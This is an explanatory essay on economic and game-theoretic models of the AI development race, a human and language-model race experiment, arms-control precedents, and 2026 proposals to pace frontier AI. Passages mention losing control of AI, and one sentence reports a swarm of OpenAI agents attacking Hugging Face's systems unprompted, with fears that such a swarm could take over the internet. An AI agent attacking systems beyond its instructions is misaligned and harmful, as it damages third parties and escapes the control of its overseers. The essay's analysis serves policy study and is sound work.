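*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest formal models of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first AI, which is extremely powerful by assumption. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

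The number μ measures how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. If μ is 10, dropping every precaution gains a team one point in a contest where capabilities usually differ by several points. If μ is 0.1, skipping precautions almost entirely determines who wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

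Take two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of finishing first rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it, so it gains ε·s·e/μ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs ε/2. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

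s = μ/(2e)

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ and e both at 1, each team chooses s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Both would do better by agreeing on complete safety, since each would still win half the time.

If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team only has to discourage the weaker one from overtaking it, which it can do by setting s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.6. The weaker team's expected payoff is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it lets the leader finish. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would also give it an expected payoff of 0.3, so it has no reason to try. With a smaller lead, the stronger team would have to take more risk.

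In a third version, each team knows only its own capability. The table gives the probability of disaster that the formulas imply in each version.

| Teams | Enmity e | μ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

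In this model, having less information never raises the chance of disaster, but having more teams usually does. Adding teams can lower the chance when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With e at 0.5 and μ at 6, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

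Today's AI developers are closest to the version of the race model in which everyone knows everything, because public tests show roughly how good each company's AI is. They are also close together. In Aghion and colleagues' model of competing firms, closeness gave rivals a reason to innovate, but here it means that a developer who slows down to take precautions is more likely to lose the race. How far this applies depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that precautions always slow a developer down. The second is that whoever finishes first takes everything, whereas the lead in AI has so far changed hands often.

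### Finishing before safety research catches up

In the 2013 model, racing affects which developer wins and how careful the winner is, but not when it wins. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) holds safety effort fixed and studies the timing. Three developers go through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses a share x for capabilities research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

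Computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do, and quadrupling the amount used for research only doubles its pace. The takeoff period then lasts T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83·√(0.5/x)

At a research share of 50%, this puts arrival at 18 months. Halving the share delays arrival only to 22 months, because a slower developer reaches each later stage with more chips. Even a share of 0.06% delays it only to 69 months. By then computing power has grown about 2,900-fold, so 0.06% of it is more than the developer's entire initial supply.

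The danger in the model is that developers lose control of their AI or that it fails catastrophically. Its hazard is the rate per month at which this happens, given that it has not happened yet:

hazard = (danger of the current model + danger of training a better one) × e^(−S)

A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, the accumulated safety knowledge, which cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. The probability of disaster is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the takeoff period. At full speed H is 1.39, so the probability of disaster is 75%.

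Slowing down has two opposite effects on H. Researchers learn more before each new stage, but everyone lives with dangerous systems for longer. In Gan's scenario, the learning has the larger effect. If researchers learned nothing from safety research, a slower takeoff would be more dangerous than a fast one.

### The cost of a month

Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces H. If a common rule slows all three developers, none of them falls behind the others, and the only cost is that profits arrive later. Gan sets this cost at 0.25% a month. The industry as a whole should therefore keep delaying as long as V is above 0.25%.

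A developer that slows down alone reduces only the hazard from its own research, which is a third of the total, so it counts the benefit as V/3. It bears the full 0.25% cost of waiting and becomes less likely to win a commercial prize that makes up half the industry's value. In the model, a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning this prize against any one rival by 2.5, so a one-month delay reduces its expected earnings by about 2.5%. It therefore accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, which means V must be at least 8.25%, or 33 times the industry's threshold.

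| Case | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each developer counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

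(The 37 months follows from the formula for T; the other figures are Gan's.)

The common rule lowers the probability of disaster by 69 percentage points. The share of this reduction that comes from ending the contest for the prize depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction. If each developer first counts all the hazard it adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the prize then accounts for only 39% of the reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the causes multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize.

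The common rule is also best only for the developers. Gan leaves out the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, which would justify more caution, and the public's gain from getting better AI sooner, which would justify less.

### Inputs that nobody has measured

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with its judgment that strict regulation would reduce the risk to 40%. The 50% research share is also an assumption. Nobody has measured how much a head start is worth, so Gan chose the value that would make racing developers pick 50%. The other forces in the model could not have made them go that fast, so the large role of the contest partly follows from this choice. If a head start were worth half as much, developers would spend 8% on research, and the risk would be 49%. If it were worth twice as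 much, they would spend 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk would be 81%.

A lower starting risk weakens the result. Gan also tried a starting risk of 25%, the probability that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The common rule then reduces the risk to 3.8%. The contest accounts for 69% of the gap if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second, an average of 44%.

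The model no longer fits if the starting risk is below about 11.8%, because developers would then use more than half their computing power for research even without a prize. In surveys of AI researchers, the median risk estimates are 5 to 10%. These estimates cover all possible futures, not just a fast takeoff, so they are not directly comparable, but they show that the model depends on a fairly pessimistic view of the danger.

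The model also fails to fit if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. Each month at a given stage is then so dangerous that hurrying through it avoids a good deal of exposure, and a developer would do better to nearly stop or to race at full speed than to choose 50%. A takeoff this short is a real possibility, since the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the period range from 9 to 18 months. If the value of a head start is instead kept from the 18-month case, developers race at maximum speed when takeoff is short, and a common rule would still slow them greatly. The direction of the result is therefore much more reliable than its size.

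Another reason to doubt the 69-month figure is that Gan assumes computing power would keep doubling every six months for nearly six years while developers used almost none of it for research. Without rivalry to attract investors, companies might buy fewer chips, and the takeoff would then take even longer.

### Sharing research, auditing it, and slowing down alone

In the model, developers would slow to the same pace as under the common rule if they all published their capability research immediately. Nobody could get ahead, so speed would no longer win the prize. They would also all work from shared knowledge, so any developer's contribution would bring the dangers and the profits forward for everyone in the same proportion. Each developer would then weigh the dangers against the profits as the whole industry would.

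Real publication is slower. Open models now trail the best closed ones by about four months, and in Gan's model a four-month head start still multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 1.35. Partial copying can even keep a contest going, as it did among Hoffman's rulers. Gan also notes that developers would keep some work private and that foreign rivals could read the rest. The model does not include deliberate misuse of published methods.

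Sharing research is different from knowing how far a rival has got. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge raised the danger. But in a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, which Gan cites, hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep holding back.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with the President on 29 September 2026. Each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and contains no terms on how fast companies may develop AI. In the model, it does not slow the race, because each developer gains as much from speeding up as it would without the accord.

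The audits could still lead companies to put more effort into safety, but racing would undo part of the benefit. If every developer used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, and raced by using all the rest for capability research, the probability of disaster would fall from 75% to 53.6%. If a common rule also limited their speed, it would fall to 4.1%. Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If developers learned a quarter more per month, the risk would be 63% at their old speed, but they would speed up and raise it to 66%.

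This conclusion applies only to the incentive to go fast. The model does not include auditors, so it cannot show whether auditors would find a dangerous system or whether a company would stop training it if they did.

One developer's restraint helps much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. A small cut would hardly affect the rivals, and if the prize were smaller, they would respond to it by speeding up. A voluntary promise by all three would not last either, because each could gain by breaking it.

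### More developers and more resources

In Gan's model, the risk of disaster is 53% with two racing developers and 81% with four, even if adding developers does not itself add hazard at a given speed. But each new developer in the model brings its own computing power, so the model does not cover the case where more companies divide the same chips and researchers.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race among firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In the model, when the same resources are divided among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed and a smaller share into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

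Once enough firms are competing, they keep racing even though each expects to lose from achieving AGI. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 100, and a 60% chance of success, worth 50 to the winner alone. The winner's expected payoff is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10. But if a rival is going to build AGI anyway, staying out has an expected payoff of −40, so a firm does better by racing. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe hurts firms whether or not they took part. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan examines a similar puzzle between states. Under investment theory, waiting is usually better when the outcome is very uncertain, yet the United States and China are accelerating while admitting that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan models their rivalry as a game in which each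 tries to move before the other.

This reasoning makes warnings by AI companies easier to believe. A company can think the race is bad for everyone, call for rules that bind all its rivals, and still spend billions to stay in it.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources always bring AGI closer, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, more resources can reduce the risk by letting firms work on safety as well as speed, so limiting everyone's chips could increase it. Restraint by one firm helps in both this model and Gan's. Here, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving slowly leads its competitors to slow down too, while in Gan's model the effect is small unless the others have to follow.

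### People in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people act as competing companies. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each played against one other person and chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" in every round without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned a player more immediately, with 2.4 instead of 1 against a rival who chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 against one who chose Unsafe. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, and tied players shared it.

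The winner could lose everything, however. The risk was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. Losers kept their earnings from the rounds. For a race of nine rounds, the average length the rules imply, each player could expect these amounts:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
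| 10% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 |

At the two higher risks, the players would do much better by both staying safe. But each has a strong reason to cheat, because the smallest lead takes the entire prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one Unsafe choice adds only a 10% risk of losing everything, so a player who makes one against a rival who never does can expect about 99.

Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted more Safe choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. Neither prediction held. They added the 10% group later, and people there chose Unsafe somewhat more often than in the other two. (A figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but its statistics and discussion support this one.)

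The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. After a rival had chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do so in the next round were about 2.4 times as high. The effect in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to Unsafe choices, was much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant and lost significance when the analysis left out players' first moves. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The data are better evidence that people match a rival's risks than that falling behind makes them reckless.

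Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it cannot show how people would have behaved without one. In Hill and Stein's survey of structural biologists, those who expected a rival planned to finish sooner and check slightly less than those who did not. The game's dangers also fell only on the player who caused them, whereas much of the harm from AI development could fall on others. That would probably give companies less reason for caution than the participants had.

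### Language models in the same race

AI systems now do part of AI developers' work, so it is useful to know how they would choose. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy, Fernández Domingos, Han and colleagues, 2026), language models played the two-player game. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
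| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The players' strategies differed in ways the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, which fits the payoffs for two players who make the same choices. GPT-5-nano was nearly always cautious. The races fell into eleven typical patterns. All eleven occurred among the humans, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

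Falling behind did not have a consistent effect either. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When it was prompted to run a company with a strong taste for risk, it instead chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). This reversal may have occurred only because choosing Unsafe put players in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in any position when its prompt did not mention risk.

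The models' instructions affected their choices more than the race did. Changing the attitude to risk described in the instructions from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If AI agents helped run a developer's research, their caution might therefore depend mostly on what the developer told them to value.

How well the models understood the game is also uncertain. Pham and colleagues tested one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. This model was not among the seven in the comparison, and larger ones may do better, but a sensible-looking choice does not prove that a model has kept track of the race.

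### When competition rewards safety

Competition can also make products safer, if customers can tell which products are safer and would themselves be harmed by unsafe ones. The Swiss founder whom Spain hired made cannons that failed less often, and an exploding cannon could kill the buyer's own gunners. Similarly, a company that uses AI to handle its accounts has good reason to pay more for a model that follows instructions and does not leak data. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, too, rival teams take few risks when skill counts for much more than cutting corners.

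The theories of racing give this argument too little weight. In Gan's model, developers earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period, so they cannot lose sales after a failure. Fernández Domingos and Han also left reputation and liability out of their game. OpenAI's statement that safety concerns would delay its share sale suggests that such concerns can cost a developer money well before any catastrophe.

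But buyers reward the kind of safety they can observe and benefit from. No customer can test whether a model would escape human control once it became much more capable. Customers also have little reason to pay extra to prevent this, because the safeguards would protect everyone, including people who paid nothing.

A developer's reputation for safety can also make its rivals more cautious. In the human experiment, players were less likely to choose Unsafe after a rival had chosen Safe, and in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a believable commitment to safety slows competitors. Both effects require rivals to see the caution and trust that it will last. Players in the experiment saw every earlier move, but a company's safety work is mostly hidden from its competitors.

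Liability could make a developer pay for harm to people who never bought anything from it. Gan's case in which each developer counts all the hazard it adds gives a rough idea of how much this might help. The risk falls from 75% to 33%, rather than to 5.8%, because developers still compete for the prize. Even that estimate may be too optimistic for the worst disasters. A court can make a company pay for a data leak, but no developer would be left to pay after a catastrophe that destroyed them all.

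## Whether competitors can hold back a technology

If a catastrophe would destroy every AI developer, they all have a reason to agree to slow down. Many people think such an agreement is hopeless because competition forces everyone to use whatever works. If they are right, restraint by one developer or country only changes who builds the most capable AI first.

### The argument from inevitability

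In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a moderate form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than people's choices do. Critics reply that inventors, customers and governments make choices all the time. Dafoe thought both sides could be right at different scales. A single society may have real choices about a technology for a while, but military and economic competition limits which choices can last across many societies and long periods. He called this mechanism military–economic adaptationism.

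The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A technology gives the societies that use it a military or economic advantage.
2. Societies without it lose wars, lose trade or copy it.
3. So, sooner or later, nearly every surviving society uses it, whatever its people wanted.

Selection between groups can spread a single technology through fear alone, without anyone being conquered. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of foreign inventions, because they don't want to be vulnerable to attack or coercion.

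The argument needs several conditions:

- The advantage is large and arrives soon enough to matter.
- Rivals can reach whoever abstains. Tokugawa Japan could neglect its guns for two centuries because no rival tested it.
- Competitors cannot make an agreement last, usually because they cannot see one another cheating.
- Using the technology does not harm the user as much as going without it would.

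The conclusion also doesn't include a date, so the argument could still be correct if AI arrived ten years later than it otherwise would. Anyone who uses it against slowing AI down therefore has to make the stronger claim that a competitor cannot tolerate even a temporary delay.

### Two treaties and an unused technology

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing or keeping germ weapons. The United States had already given them up in 1969. Its leaders doubted that a country with nuclear weapons needed a weapon that took days to work and depended on the weather. They also did not want poorer countries to acquire a cheap means of mass killing.

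The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. The convention did not provide for inspections, and a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

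Both countries had reason to fear an epidemic that could spread back to them, but this did not stop the Soviet programme. The case shows how easily a ban can fail when nobody can check compliance. It is also evidence against the view that competition makes developing a technology inevitable, because the United States did not restart its own biological weapons programme despite its suspicions, and it did not lose the Cold War as a result. Nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, so the United States gave up only a small advantage.

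The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited systems for shooting down nuclear missiles. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each, with 100 interceptors per site, and they reduced this to one site each in 1974. Such defences were of doubtful use against a large attack, since the attacker could add warheads and decoys more cheaply than the defender could add interceptors. Both governments also came to fear that each side's defences would lead the other to build more missiles. They had disagreed about this in 1967, when the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the argument and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, objected that defence was moral.

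Cheating on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was much easier to detect than cheating on the ban on germ weapons. A missile defence needs huge radars, and the treaty barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites found a radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty limited deployment more than research, and it ended in 2002, after thirty years, when the United States decided that missile defences had become useful enough against smaller countries' missiles and withdrew to build them.

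Human reproductive cloning is a civilian technology that nobody is known to have used. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and Chinese researchers reported two cloned monkeys in 2018. Many countries ban the cloning of people, although the United States has no federal ban. A secret attempt could be hard to detect, but a cloned child would give a country no military or economic advantage, and most scientists consider the risks to the child unacceptable. Rival countries do not share a fear of some disaster from cloning, but they compete so little over it that restraint does not depend on one. Cloning shows that people do not use everything they can invent, but it is weak evidence that they would hold back a technology that would make its owners rich.

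These are only three cases, and AI is more useful than any of the technologies involved. Like biological weapons, it is also hard to monitor. A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show what its chips are training. Restraint over AI would therefore depend heavily on a shared fear of disaster and on a better way to monitor rivals.

### When two selfish firms would slow down

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how much shared fear it takes for competitors to hold back a technology. In the model, two firms care only about their own profits, and no government forces them to slow down. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1.

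There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at rate β when its rival's capability does the same. Since α is larger than β, both earn more if they advance together.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. In the model, two firms level with the threshold pace by advancing at speed g. Their profits then grow at g(α − β) a year. If they discount future profits at a rate r, each dollar of current yearly profit makes the firm worth

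1/(r − g(α − β))

If they race instead, profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster may end them. With a constant hazard λ, the value is

1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Suppose r is 0.05, α − β is 0.02 and g is 0.5. Pacing is worth 1/0.04, or 25, and racing is worth 1/(0.03 + λ). The two are equal when λ is 0.01, roughly a 1% chance a year of losing everything. Above that, joint pacing is worth more, because racing only raises profit growth from 1% to 2% a year. The discount rate cancels out of this comparison.

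Knowing that both would do better by pacing does not settle what they will do. In an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing only its own behaviour, and this condition has its own cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

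The lower cutoff is the same 0.01 as in the payoff comparison. The upper cutoff depends on α, because a firm that slows alone gives up growth while its rival keeps advancing. If α is 0.05 and β is 0.03, the upper cutoff is 0.025. Above that cutoff, a firm that is slightly ahead gains from slowing for a while even if it expects its rival never to slow.

| Hazard per year | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Equilibrium if capabilities are visible | Longest delay in seeing a rival's progress that still allows pacing |
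|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 25 | 28.6 | Racing | None |
| 0.011 | 25 | 24.4 | Racing or pacing | 1.7 years |
| 0.015 | 25 | 22.2 | Racing or pacing | 9.6 years |
| 0.03 | 25 | 16.7 | Pacing | Any |

In the middle two rows, each firm matches what it expects the other to do, whether racing or pacing. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma that Martin saw between OpenAI and Anthropic, in which each would gain by racing whatever the other did. Two firms in this range need confidence in each other more than they need penalties. But one firm cannot create that confidence just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that waits for a rival who never stops racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start.

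The case for pausing also depends on how far capabilities are already ahead of safety, because existing systems remain dangerous during a pause. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.02, two equally capable firms should pause if safety can catch up within about nine years. With a hazard of 0.012, they should pause only if it can catch up within a little over two years. If safety needs longer than that, the firms lose more by waiting than they gain, so they keep racing.

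Faster safety progress and more patient firms both favour pacing. Counting the harm a disaster does to other people, which the firms in the model ignore, would also favour it. But the model assumes that firms know where the safety threshold is and agree on how dangerous it is to cross. AI developers do not know where it is, and a firm that believes the hazard is 0.005 will race against one that believes it is 0.03.

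### Why secrecy makes pacing harder

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's progress becomes visible only when the firm deploys a model, after a fixed delay. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace can race unseen for the whole delay. If the delay is one year and g is 0.5, it builds a lead equal to half a year of racing before its rival can respond. The rival may then race too, but it will not catch up, so the firm that cheated keeps the larger profits until a disaster ends them.

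The last column of the table gives the longest delay at which firms can still keep pacing. When the hazard is barely above the lower cutoff, firms have little to lose by starting a race, so even a short delay is enough to tempt them. At a hazard of 0.03, they can keep pacing however long the delay. But with any delay, racing is also an equilibrium at every hazard, so under secrecy a high hazard no longer guarantees that firms will pace.

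The delays of 1.7 and 9.6 years should not be taken literally, since the profits of AI developers change far faster than 5% a year. If profits, discounting and risk all moved ten times as fast, they would shrink to about two months and one year. Developers often test models internally for months before releasing them, so delays of that size are realistic. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through outside evaluators working inside the company.

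### Calls to slow down in 2026

AI developers began to discuss pacing openly in mid-2026. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. It did not yet call for a slowdown. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The statement described intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone.

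By August the leading developers seemed to be slowing anyway. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. Soon afterwards, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the situation to a yellow flag in motor racing, which tells drivers to slow down and forbids overtaking. He noted that the comparison was imperfect because the developers had no formal agreement.

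*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. He considered the 2023 calls for a pause premature, because studying the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

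His plan had three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to only the first step. The second is legally difficult because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei said parts of the second step would need government support.

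According to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised to give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also said Amodei was right. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the full plan. Altman promised to match only the evaluator access, which does not itself slow anyone down.

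Some commentators saw commercial motives in the calls for pacing. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the calls may be sincere but argues that the developers would also gain time to deal with problems their rapid progress had created for them. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the largest models may not be a good sales pitch. Firms with only selfish motives can still pace development, as they can in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But such motives are a reason to worry about the terms of an agreement, because established companies could use it to protect their profits from newcomers.

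### Pauses that outsiders cannot check

Two developers then slowed down without waiting for an agreement. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company later described the pause as a "real competitive cost" and said it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards.

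On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). He called this a substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier. Its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that funds had to buy the shares that day because Anthropic was joining a stock index, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

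These decisions count against the strongest version of the inevitability argument, in which no competitor can slow down at all, but they were small. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety-related work, but that smaller research projects continued and would make up for part of the delay. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a developer that made no progress for six weeks would still advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it had the year before.

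Outsiders also cannot easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It accepts that there probably was a delay, because Anthropic mentioned one of more than a month in its share sale documents, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research aimed at more capable ones. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research counts.

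Embedded evaluators could help, but thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they are not getting the full access companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators may also check the wrong thing for this purpose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing becomes easier when rivals learn how far a firm has got. An evaluator who confirms that a company follows its own safety rules but keeps the company's progress confidential does not shorten the delay before rivals learn of that progress, and this delay tempts firms to cheat.

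OpenAI's plan to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, comes closer to the remedy in the model. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that outsiders cannot verify the figures, because they come from OpenAI's internal code. It also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted the figures are hard to compare between developers and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Even so, a rival would learn more from an imperfect figure than from none.

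### What governments have done

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about who should set the limits. In an essay published on the same day as Amodei's announcement, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Diario TI notes that OpenAI did not say in the essay who would check this or what would happen to a developer that broke the agreement.

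In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law rather than a voluntary understanding. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and it would limit both the pace of development and the use of AI to improve itself. Public agencies or licensed testers could block a model, and developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Where either racing or pacing is possible, a law could move firms to pacing because each would know that the others faced the same rule. It could also help when firms think the danger is too low to justify slowing down, since no voluntary understanding would last in that case.

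The US government has not gone that far. In August it was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, which would control when the public gets a model but not how fast developers build the next one. The White House accord of September does not limit their speed either. The United States and China have also agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which may help each government learn about accidents in the other's country and could build some trust, but does not slow either country down.

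Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives China as his main reason, since he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to the Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would combine pacing with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and better protection against model theft.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions the assumption that Chinese developers would keep their pace if American developers slowed down. It estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American models and copy methods that others have already shown to work. If American developers held each new model back for another six months, Chinese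 developers would have to wait longer for something to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

Limits on chips or on automated research would be riskier, because they would slow American progress itself and not only its release. ChinaTalk predicts that they would use up part of the American lead, but probably not all of it, because China is short of chips. Nobody has tried such a policy, however, and Chinese developers might find more improvements of their own if they had less to copy. Still, the forecast suggests that the United States could slow down somewhat before reaching an agreement with China, provided that the slowdown ended or China joined it before the lead ran out.

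## Humans and advanced AI as competitors

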